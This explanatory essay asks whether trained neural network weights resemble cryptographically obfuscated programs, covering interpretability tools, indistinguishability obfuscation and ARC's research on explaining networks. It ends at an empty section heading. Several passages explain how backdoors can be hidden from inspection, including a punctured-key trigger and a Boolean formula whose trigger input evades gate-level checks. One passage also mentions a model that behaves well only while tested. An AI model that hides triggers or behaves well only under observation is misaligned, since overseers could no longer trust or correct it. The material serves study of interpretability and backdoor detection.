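# Do trained neural network weights resemble obfuscated programs?

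## Background: trained networks and obfuscated programs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets from data. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights. Anyone who has the weights can look at each one and run the network on any input, but the weights come with no explanation of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one by working back from the weights and the network's internal states to a description a person can follow.

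Cryptographers have long worked on program obfuscation, the opposite of interpretability. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, strong kinds of obfuscation exist, and they limit what any method for explaining arbitrary programs can achieve. How much those limits matter for interpretability depends on whether ordinary training produces anything that resembles an obfuscated program.

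### How a transformer computes

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, usually a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps at each position in the text. The network then goes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in, in two steps:

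x ← x + Attention(x, and the residual stream at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. The head scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values using those proportions. A fourth matrix maps the average back into the residual stream.

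The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies x by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are the neurons. A common choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token. (Real transformers also rescale x before each step, a detail that changes little here.)

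The weights are the same for every input, while the intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the input. Activations include the residual stream and the neuron values. Any meaning that coordinate 512 of the residual stream has comes from the matrices that add to it and the matrices that later multiply it, not from the architecture.

Training begins with random weights. The network predicts the next token on a batch of text, and a loss function scores the result, typically as the average of −log(probability given to the correct token). An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient: for every weight w, how fast the loss L would change if w changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

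w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the step size. Practical optimisers refine this rule, and developers repeat it over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training change the loss, for instance to reward helpful answers, but keep the mechanism.

The usual loss depends on a network's outputs, not on how easy its computation is to understand. Many different sets of weights can implement the same behaviour. For example, reordering the neurons of an MLP, along with the matching rows and columns of its two weight matrices, changes the weights but not the function they compute. Some implementations of a behaviour may be much easier to follow than others, and gradient descent ends up at one of them.

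### Features, superposition and circuits

Interpretability researchers describe the inside of a network in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French. The usual model treats each feature as a direction in activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory that follows from this model, in which an activation vector is a weighted sum of directions:

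x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is that feature's value on the current input. Most features are absent from most inputs, so most aᵢ are zero.

If all the directions were at right angles to one another, projecting x onto dᵢ would recover aᵢ. But an m-dimensional space can hold at most m such directions, so a network that represents more than m features has to let some directions overlap. This is called superposition. It causes interference, because a projection onto one direction also picks up part of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

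A small example shows how features can share a dimension while losing little information. Suppose two features have non-negative values a₁ and a₂, stored in a single dimension as x = a₁ − a₂. When only the first feature is active, x equals a₁. When only the second is active, −x equals a₂. Applying a ReLU to x and to −x recovers both values exactly, except when the two features are active together. If each is active independently with probability p, both are active on a fraction p² of inputs, while the variance of each feature shrinks only in proportion to p. The share of variance that this decoder misses therefore goes to zero as the features get rarer. By contrast, according to Shi and colleagues, a linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

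The same gap between decoders appears at larger scale. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly as the square of the number of features active at once. Sparse optimisation, a slower procedure that searches for a short list of features that account for x, can succeed with a width that grows only linearly in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. So someone who knows the feature directions and uses the right decoder can fully recover features even when they are crowded together, but nobody is given the directions in a trained network.

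Superposition was originally proposed to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. But a polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of superposition. If a set of perfectly orthogonal feature directions is rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to a mixture of features, even though no two features overlap. In that case, a change of coordinates is enough to separate the features.

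A circuit is a set of network parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation using the features the network represents. For example, a circuit might consist of a few attention heads that find an earlier mention of a name and later heads that use the result to predict the name again.

Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means removing or replacing a part of the network and measuring how the output changes. They may set an activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on some other input. If a proposed circuit is right, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should leave the behaviour largely intact. The results can mislead, because setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and when two parts do the same job, ablating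 only one of them may have almost no effect. Some intervention of this kind is still necessary because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a feature that fits a neat verbal description may not be one that the network uses.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for estimating feature directions when nobody knows them. It is a small network, separate from the one under study. Researchers record activations x from the larger network on a great deal of text and train the SAE to rebuild them through two equations:

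f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns x into f, a list usually many times longer than x. Its nonlinearity σ may be a ReLU, or a rule that keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder produces the reconstruction x̂ by summing the columns of W_dec, weighted by the entries of f, and adding a constant vector. Ideally, the columns of W_dec match the directions dᵢ of the superposition model and the entries of f match the values aᵢ. This match isn't guaranteed, so researchers call the entries of an SAE's dictionary by a neutral name, latents.

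Training has to balance two aims. In the ReLU version the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f),

with the reconstruction error first and a penalty on activity second. Without the penalty, the SAE could learn something useless. Give it two latents for each coordinate of x, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, and it rebuilds every activation perfectly while revealing nothing about features. Raising λ forces the SAE to explain each activation with fewer latents, which are easier for a person to label and check, but the reconstruction gets worse. For this reason people usually report an SAE's error together with the average number of latents active on a token.

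The standard measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over recorded activations and x̄ is the mean activation. The FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that always returns the mean. SAEs on language models have an FVU well above zero at useful levels of sparsity.

FVU has two limitations. First, it weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may differ from how much they matter for the output. Researchers therefore also replace x with x̂ in the network and measure how much its predictions worsen. Second, a low FVU doesn't show that the dictionary has found the features the network uses, because a dictionary can reconstruct x well from other latents. Researchers can check whether each feature was recovered in a toy model, where they chose the features, but they have no known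 set of features to compare against in a language model.

### What it means to obfuscate a program

When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, they also suggested a "one-way compiler", which would turn a readable program into an incomprehensible one and which nobody could feasibly run in reverse. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2007) formalised this idea in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper. They define an obfuscator as an efficient randomised compiler O that takes a program P and returns a program O(P) that computes the same function. O(P) must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an efficient algorithm can work out from the code of O(P), it could also work out without the code, just by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs.

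This would be the worst case for someone trying to understand a neural network, because having the weights would be no better than having access to a chat window.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their main argument uses two programs that share two long random secrets, α and β. Program C returns β on input α and zero on every other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only query C and D will almost never guess α, so they cannot tell C from a program that always returns zero. But someone who has code for C can give it to D and get a 1, however scrambled the code is, because D tests only what the code does. The full proof combines C and D into one program and handles further complications for logic circuits, whose inputs have a fixed length. It yields a family of functions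 for which anyone with any efficient implementation can reconstruct the original source, though queries alone reveal essentially nothing.

The result also holds for obfuscators that only approximately preserve behaviour and, if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard, even for constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which are close to idealised neurons. However, it gives little reason to expect that a reader can understand a given piece of obfuscated code. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the functions in their proof are contrived, and the theorem leaves open whether weaker kinds of obfuscation can protect other programs. They also proposed weaker definitions, one of which has since become the main focus of the field.

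Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, introduce indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) with a polynomial. The expression (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶ and its expansion into eight terms are two ways to compute the same thing. Publishing the expansion hides which one someone started from, because the expansion is a canonical form, the same for every equivalent expression. But for polynomials in many variables, a canonical form can be exponentially longer than a clever formula. As a substitute, iO requires that, for any two circuits of the same size that give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other, though the two obfuscations need not be identical.

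This guarantee makes iO as good at hiding secrets as any other way of obscuring a program at a comparable size, though it does not ensure that any particular fact stays hidden. If every implementation of a function exposes a secret, as with the contrived functions above, then the obfuscated version exposes it too. Suppose instead that a readable program P exposes a secret that another implementation, Q, hides. Padding the smaller of the two with idle gates makes their sizes match, so no efficient algorithm can distinguish iO(P) from iO(Q). iO(Q) exposes nothing that Q did not, because anyone with Q could have run the obfuscator on it. Therefore iO(P) hides the secret as well.

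For years nobody knew whether iO was possible. The first candidate construction came in 2013, and a long cycle of attacks and repairs followed. Every construction before 2020 needed hardness assumptions devised for the purpose, several of which turned out to be false. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction that needs only four assumptions, all previously studied outside obfuscation. Two concern the difficulty of solving linear equations with noise added to the answers. The third concerns a Diffie–Hellman-type problem in groups with a special pairing operation. The fourth is that a very shallow circuit can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. Jain, Lin and Sahai later reduced the list to three. These assumptions are unproven, like almost all in cryptography, but many other cryptographic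 systems rely on similar ones. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break this construction, and researchers are still working on replacements that would withstand one.

### How far obfuscation is from practical use

Informal methods for hiding code have a poor record against determined attackers. Jain and colleagues mention a 2021 contest in which attackers broke all 97 obfuscated programs before the contest ended. Provably secure methods, by contrast, are far too slow to use.

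Much of the computation comes from the two-step route that many constructions take. They first build functional encryption, a scheme in which a special key reveals the value of one chosen function on encrypted data and nothing else, and then convert it into iO. The standard conversion runs the encryption procedure recursively for each bit of the program's input. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace this recursion with matrix products and, in a version revised in June 2026, estimate that this makes the conversion step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. They still describe iO as far from practical. By their estimates, the improved step takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time, so if it took one nanosecond, running the obfuscated program would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, about two million times the age of the universe. Similarly, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik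 Buterin wrote in the same month that cautiously configured schemes had expected running times longer than the lifetime of the universe, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*.

Experiments with working code have produced more manageable figures, but only for much smaller programs. Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation that includes Suegami, has been building early implementations. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If four bits is the length of the input, a table with sixteen rows would describe everything the circuit does, while 50 gigabytes is enough to store a language model with 25 billion weights at two bytes each. Even that file size may understate what full iO would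 require. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the implementation that summer encrypted a fixed key rather than the whole circuit, left out one of the steps needed for full iO, and used settings that might be too optimistic about security. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more as a goal for 2026.

In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed a signature scheme whose security requires obfuscation. They published it without any because the overhead was too large, even with a method whose output size grows only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the original circuit. In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) claim a practical demonstration of obfuscation on a standard test circuit of six logic gates. However, their method keeps a secret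 key inside tamper-proof hardware, so it is a poor comparison for a neural network whose weights are all open to inspection.

Nothing known rules out much lower overheads in future. Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that secure and efficient iO must make some circuits larger, assuming that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient randomised algorithm. But the minimum increase they establish for a circuit of s gates is only on the order of s/log s gates, which for a billion gates is a few per cent, give or take a constant factor.

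Obfuscated neural networks can exist despite the overhead of obfuscation. When a and b are each 0 or 1, a single ReLU neuron computes "a and b" as ReLU(a + b − 1), and "not a" is 1 − a. Every logic circuit can be built from these two operations. Anyone with an obfuscated circuit could therefore copy it, gate by gate, into the weights of a network of roughly the same size, and the weights would be as hard to interpret as the circuit. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses iO to show that no efficient method can catch backdoors in arbitrary circuits of reasonable size, a limit that covers networks of this sort. But a cryptographer would have to construct such a network on purpose, while the networks in use are produced by gradient descent, so this construction doesn't establish whether trained networks resemble obfuscated ones.

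## What it would mean for a trained network to be obfuscated

Networks can be unreadable for different reasons, only some of which amount to obfuscation. A network is strictly obfuscated if the process that produced it meets a cryptographic definition such as iO. It is informally obfuscated if it has a compact internal structure that no practical method can recover from the weights. It is entangled but recoverable if its structure is spread across many weights but a practical method can separate it. It is unstructured if it has no description much shorter than the weights themselves, as with a long list of memorised facts or randomness left over from the start of training. Different parts of one network can fall into different categories.

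### Hard cases

Strict obfuscation doesn't guarantee that code is hard to read. A compiler for circuits with four input bits could compute all sixteen answers and return them as a table. Two circuits with the same behaviour would produce the same table, so nobody could tell which one the compiler started from. This perfectly satisfies the definition of iO for circuits this small. The table hides how the original circuit worked, but anyone can read what it did for every input.

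Entangled weights can be easier to interpret than they look. An engineer could apply a random rotation to a transformer's residual stream and adjust every matrix that multiplies it or adds to it. Leaving aside details of the rescaling step, the network would behave exactly as before, but those matrices would have new entries, and no single coordinate would mean what it used to. Someone inspecting weights one at a time would see noise. A method that searches for directions, such as an SAE, doesn't depend on the coordinates, so it should work about as well as before.

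Whether a network counts as entangled or informally obfuscated depends partly on the state of research. A better method or a bigger budget can change the classification even if the weights stay the same.

A network that has memorised a random phone book is unstructured. No pattern links the names to the numbers, so a lookup table is about the shortest description of what the network does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that looks for mathematical explanations of how networks behave, says in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no better one exists. On this view, an unstructured network may be tedious to describe, but nothing about how it works is hidden.

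Leftover randomness is harder to classify. A network's starting weights usually come from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into billions of numbers. Those numbers therefore have a very short description, and if the generator is good enough, no feasible method can find it. This technically meets the definition of informal obfuscation. But knowing the seed would not explain what the network does, so it makes sense to count only structure that helps someone predict the network's behaviour. A circuit for a cryptographic hash function raises the opposite problem. The circuit is structured, and its design can be short and public, but its outputs have no pattern that anyone can use. ARC expects that nobody can do better than to treat them as random.

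### Obfuscation as a property of a process

The definition of iO applies to a compiler. A single obfuscated circuit can't be defined in the same way, because for any fixed piece of code there is some short, fast program with the code's secret written into it. That program "breaks" the code, even if nobody knows how to find it. A security guarantee therefore has to be that no efficient attacker does well on average over random bits that the compiler draws and the attacker doesn't know.

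Inspecting one set of weights can't settle whether a network is strictly obfuscated. But training is also a randomized process that outputs a program. It takes data D and a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and returns weights θ = T(D, s). The well-posed question is whether T hides structure. Given the weights from a typical run, can an efficient method recover how the network computes its answers, or does having the weights offer little more than being able to run the network?

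Training starts from examples, so there may never have been a readable program to recover, whereas a cryptographic compiler always starts from a program that someone wrote. Another difference is that obfuscation is secure only if whoever runs the compiler discards its random bits or keeps them secret, while an AI developer can keep a complete record of the training data and random seed.

That record could matter a great deal, as the backdoor construction in Christiano and colleagues' proof illustrates. The attacker obfuscates a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored version contains a "punctured" key that works on every input except one, the trigger, where the attacker inserts a wrong answer. No efficient method can tell whether a given input is the trigger from the obfuscated code alone. Someone with the original key can tell immediately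 by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the program's output. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might likewise be enough to find a hidden trigger in a trained network, despite any obfuscation. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their iO construction, and that informal obfuscation is much more plausible.

A network might therefore be obfuscated for an outsider who downloads the weights and perfectly explicable to the developer who trained it.

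### A formula with a hidden term

A small formula makes informal and recoverable hiding easier to tell apart. Thomas Read found a family of formulas, which Christiano and colleagues describe, that contain a backdoor no single gate gives away. With four inputs, each either 0 or 1, the formula is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

where ∨ means "or" and writing two terms side by side means "and". Compare it with the much simpler formula x₄x₃. The two agree on fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs. They differ only on 1110, where x₄x₃ gives 0 and the longer formula gives 1.

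Someone looking for a backdoor might run the formula on the suspicious input and check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of values. On 1110, none does:

| Gate | Values it receives on 1110 | Inputs, out of 16, that give the same values |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ and x₂ | 0, 1 | 4 |
| x₁ or (x₄x₂) | 1, 0 | 6 |
| (x₁ ∨ x₄x₂) and x₂ | 1, 1 | 6 |
| x₄ and x₃ | 0, 1 | 4 |
| the inner bracket's result or (x₄x₃) | 1, 0 | 4 |
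| the outer bracket's result and x₃ | 1, 1 | 5 |

Algebra exposes what the gates conceal. Multiplying out the inner bracket gives x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂, since x₂ "and" itself is just x₂. Adding x₄x₃ and multiplying by x₃ gives

x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃.

The middle term is redundant, because whenever it is true, x₄x₃ is also true. Removing it leaves x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The extra term x₁x₂x₃ now appears explicitly, and the final "or" gate receives the values 1 and 0, in that order, only on the input 1110.

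The gap widens with more input bits. With 41 bits, the trigger is forty ones followed by a zero. In the simplified formula, the term responsible is true on about one input in a trillion, so it would stand out immediately. In the nested version, which has 117 gates, every gate still receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of inputs.

This is a case of entangled but recoverable structure. Simplifying from the innermost bracket outwards leaves only two terms at each step, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the formula. It would be informal obfuscation if nobody could find the right sequence of rewrites in a reasonable time. That could happen for formulas in general, because computer scientists believe there is no efficient way to decide whether two arbitrary formulas always agree.

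### Measuring by the size and cost of an explanation

We can compare the four conditions by how large an adequate explanation is relative to the network, and how much compute it takes to find one relative to training.

| Condition | Size of the explanation | Cost of finding it from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly obfuscated | Often small, since the original program will do | Infeasible for whatever the compiler succeeds in hiding |
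| Informally obfuscated | Small | Far more than training |
| Entangled but recoverable | Small | Similar to training, or less |
| Unstructured | About as large as the weights | Low, since there is nothing to find beyond the list itself |

A network is close to being obfuscated when it has a small explanation that would take far more computation to find than training took. The size of the explanation alone is a poor guide, because an unstructured network needs the largest explanation but has the least hidden structure.

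ARC has the most definite version of this measure. It requires an explanation that an algorithm can use, even if no person can follow it. The explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, so a network could meet ARC's standard without being readable to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a different aim in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*, where they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

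The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states the standard formally. A training algorithm T turns a random seed into weights θ. An explaining algorithm E, running alongside it with the same seed, builds up an explanation π. Two limits apply:

size of π ≤ constant × size of θ

running time of E ≤ constant × running time of T

An estimator then uses θ and π to predict the network's average output over random inputs. If the estimator may take as long as N runs of the network, its mean squared error must be at most Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output across inputs. This is the mean squared error of averaging the network's outputs on N random inputs. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from trials. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

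One loophole is that π could simply state the average. ARC closes it by attaching a randomly chosen context to each question, so the explanation has to help with questions nobody could list in advance. The random context also deals with the trivial program that has one network's secret written into it.

When a network has structure, using it can take far fewer runs than random sampling. Suppose a network produces a disastrous output only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs to produce one such output. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

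The standard also allows for facts that have no explanation. ARC gives the example of a circuit with a hundred input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that the other ninety bits are irrelevant, but it shouldn't try to account for the 49%, which is an accident. The estimator can find that figure by checking all 1,024 cases.

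For the same reason, a completely random network is an easy case. ARC believes it has an algorithm that matches sampling on wide MLPs with random weights, and the explanation it needs is empty. The algorithm tracks how statistics such as means and correlations change from layer to layer. Trained networks are harder, and ARC had made only partial progress on two-layer MLPs in which the first layer stays random and the second is trained. By this measure, random weights and obfuscated weights are at opposite extremes, though both might look like noise.

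ARC has also tried to measure how good an explanation is, in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first part counts the coincidences that the explanation assumes, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems given them. Alignment Research Center researchers work through the example of a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an "or" adds 1 bit to the first part. An "or" gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, remain in the second part.

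The circuit has two halves, one of which is the negation of the other. Noticing how the NOT gates match up adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes about 15 bits of surprise, so the total barely changes, at 107 bits. Noticing that every "and" in one half corresponds to an "or" in the other adds 7 more bits and removes all the remaining surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true. The total then falls to 23 bits. This circuit is far from obfuscated, yet an explanation that was more than half complete had barely improved on the observation about the last gate.

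### Why finding an explanation might be cheap

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts its argument by comparing the size of an explanation with the size of the network it explains. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. If an explanation of some behaviour, such as the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile" in its output, also fits into 175 billion numbers, then a blind search through possible explanations would take no longer than a blind search through possible networks. If training instead improves a network by small random changes, the explanation must be updated after each one, and the update must be no larger than the change to the network. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but ARC thought the argument would plausibly extend to it.

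However, an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off under rules that take about 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in how the grid evolves might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC responds that such a pattern can only have a large effect if it appears often when someone runs the game, in which case a search using about as much computation as running the game would find it. This response keeps the limit on the computation needed to find an explanation but gives up the strict limit on the explanation's size. ARC said at the time that it had no strong argument that explanations are tractable to find in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample either.

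### Whether short explanations always exist

All of this assumes that there is something to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle": if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. A trained network is such a coincidence in that it predicts text far better than we would expect a network with random weights to. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the principle into a conjecture about circuits.

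The circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate can run backwards, and they turn 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does would be around e⁻¹⁰²⁴. But some circuits have this property for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones.

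The conjecture is that some efficient algorithm, given a circuit C and a piece of advice π, accepts every circuit with the property when the advice is suitable, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The suitable advice must be of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of C). If 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Few complexity theorists believe that. Allowing exceptions for 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker, because the advice only has to be convincing and need not be a proof.

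Cryptographic obfuscation is compatible with the conjecture because it only makes a short explanation hard to find, and the conjecture concerns whether one exists. If someone obfuscates a circuit that has the property, the advice can include the original circuit, the random bits the compiler used and an account of why the compiler preserves behaviour. The checking algorithm can then rerun the compiler and compare its output with the obfuscated circuit.

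In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a version of the conjecture about neural networks. Calling a property a coincidence requires a baseline, a kind of network whose outputs on different inputs are close to independent. Using a standard approximation, they show that very wide networks with random weights behave this way exactly when the neurons' nonlinear function averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin, meets this condition, but the ReLU does not. In a random ReLU network, the outputs for different inputs become more alike as depth increases. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from the ReLU fixes this.

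For random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, the proposed coincidence is that no input of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every coordinate. This seems to need a correction as printed. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of all-negative outputs is one. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property by chance, and no algorithm could find acceptable advice for all of these networks while finding none for 99% of random networks. Checking the signs of only half the outputs would make the property rare.

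Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They suggest that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That inference also requires that gradient descent can reach such circuits, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, including any that nobody could ever come across.

### The dispute over explaining everything

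David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has criticised ARC's programme in detail, and the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts. Matolcsi doubts the no-coincidence principle itself. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which holds that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, whose rows are all at right angles to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for why it should be.

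Matolcsi's larger objection concerns facts that a network has learned from the world. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The historical reasons lie outside the network, so an explanation of the network has to include the association as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, it's hard to decide which ones to exclude. The observed regularity "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" could also be included as a brute fact, and then the explanation would be useless for detecting a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

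The budget also poses a problem, because explaining a network could take far more compute than training it, even if the network isn't obfuscated. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A search that rewards tidy explanations might derive the law of gravity, which the model hasn't learned, and this kind of work has no natural limit. A similar problem arises when a model uses a search engine or runs code, because its success then depends on facts that aren't in its weights.

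ARC's position had shifted by 2026. In a reply, someone who appears to be Paul Christiano, who had returned to lead ARC, conceded that treating logical facts as brute facts would have been a serious problem and said that ARC no longer intends to. In a purely computational setting, everything should have an explanation. For instance, if losing a queen makes a chess program much less likely to beat a given opponent, it should be possible to calculate the size of that drop from the program's structure more accurately than by playing a batch of games. Brute facts enter only through data from the outside world, and ARC aims to assume the simplest ones that suffice. "Obama" following "Barack" can be assumed because it is a simple fact that takes up a tiny share of a model's weights, but "this model always behaves well" shouldn't be, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

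The newer plan also removes much of the budgeting problem, because researchers no longer have to choose which behaviours to explain. A network with a trillion weights gets a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which should help with any typical question about the network. The estimator handles accidental details by using more computation. ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to include, and it hopes that whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss will cover everything the model could have learned. This problem is cleaner than the one Matolcsi described, but ARC has not yet shown that it can solve it for a realistic network.

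Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) reduces ARC's programme of explaining neural networks to two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano, who leads the programme, considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it in the first place, which he considers less likely than not. If the first is right and the second is wrong for the networks that training produces, then those networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, because their explanations exist but are infeasible to find. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI takes over the work.

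### Five tests

Nobody can yet compute how large a full explanation of a large network would be or how much work it would take, so the practical evidence comes from five simpler experiments. The expected result of each depends on the condition. The expectations in the strict obfuscation column are for a program whose workings the compiler manages to hide, unlike the sixteen-row table above.

| Test | Strictly obfuscated | Informally obfuscated | Entangled but recoverable | Unstructured |
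|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial explanations recover partial behaviour | No, beyond what running the program reveals | Little, until most of the structure is clear | Yes, increasingly | Yes, one stored item at a time |
| Intermediate values are readable | No | Not by affordable methods | Yes, in the right coordinates | Only as markers for stored items |
| Edits have predictable effects | No | Rarely | Yes, along the right directions | Yes for single items, with no wider effect |
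| Separate training runs agree | On behaviour, with no visible match inside | On behaviour, with little visible match inside | Yes, after a change of coordinates | On the stored facts, but not on where they are |
| Small damage does small harm | Probably not | No clear expectation | Usually | Usually |

The first test replaces part of a network with what an explanation predicts for it, and measures how much of the original performance remains. Only explanations that depend on the network's internals count. A few trials would show that an obfuscated calculator adds, and replacing the whole program with the explanation "it adds" would preserve its behaviour perfectly without revealing how the code works. A poor result for a partial explanation is also ambiguous. In ARC's circuit with two opposite halves, the pattern of NOT gates was a correct observation about a simple design, but it was worth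 almost nothing on its own.

Researchers usually check whether intermediate values are readable by training a small decoder to predict some property of the input from the activations. The decoder has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the property itself from a scrambled copy of the input, and its success would then be weak evidence that the network had computed the property.

Edits provide stronger evidence, as long as the researcher predicts the result beforehand. It's hard to change one chosen behaviour and leave the rest alone unless you understand something about the mechanism. Agreement between training runs is also informative, because a randomised obfuscator produces different-looking code each time it runs on the same program. If independently trained networks contain matching parts, training isn't scrambling those parts the way an obfuscator would. However, two networks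 can have their neurons in different orders, so a researcher has to line them up before concluding that the networks differ.

Tolerance of damage is the weakest of the five. Encrypted values tend to turn into nonsense when someone alters them, so we would expect an obfuscated program to be fragile. But a program that runs many obfuscated copies and takes a majority vote would still work after losing several of them, and it would be just as hard to read.

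In all of these tests, a positive result is more conclusive than a negative one. If researchers find structure in the weights, and interventions confirm that the network uses it, then that part of the network isn't obfuscated. If they find nothing, the part may be obfuscated, but it may also be unstructured, or they may have run out of money or looked for the wrong kind of structure. Anyone who tested Read's formula only by checking the values at each gate would have found no structure, even though a few lines of school algebra are enough to work the formula out.

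## Whether gradient training could produce obfuscated weights

Ordinary training isn't designed to hide how a network works, so it would be strange if the resulting weights resembled the output of a cryptographic compiler. But ordinary training doesn't reward readability either. The arguments on both sides are informal, and there are serious objections to every premise.

### Small useful steps

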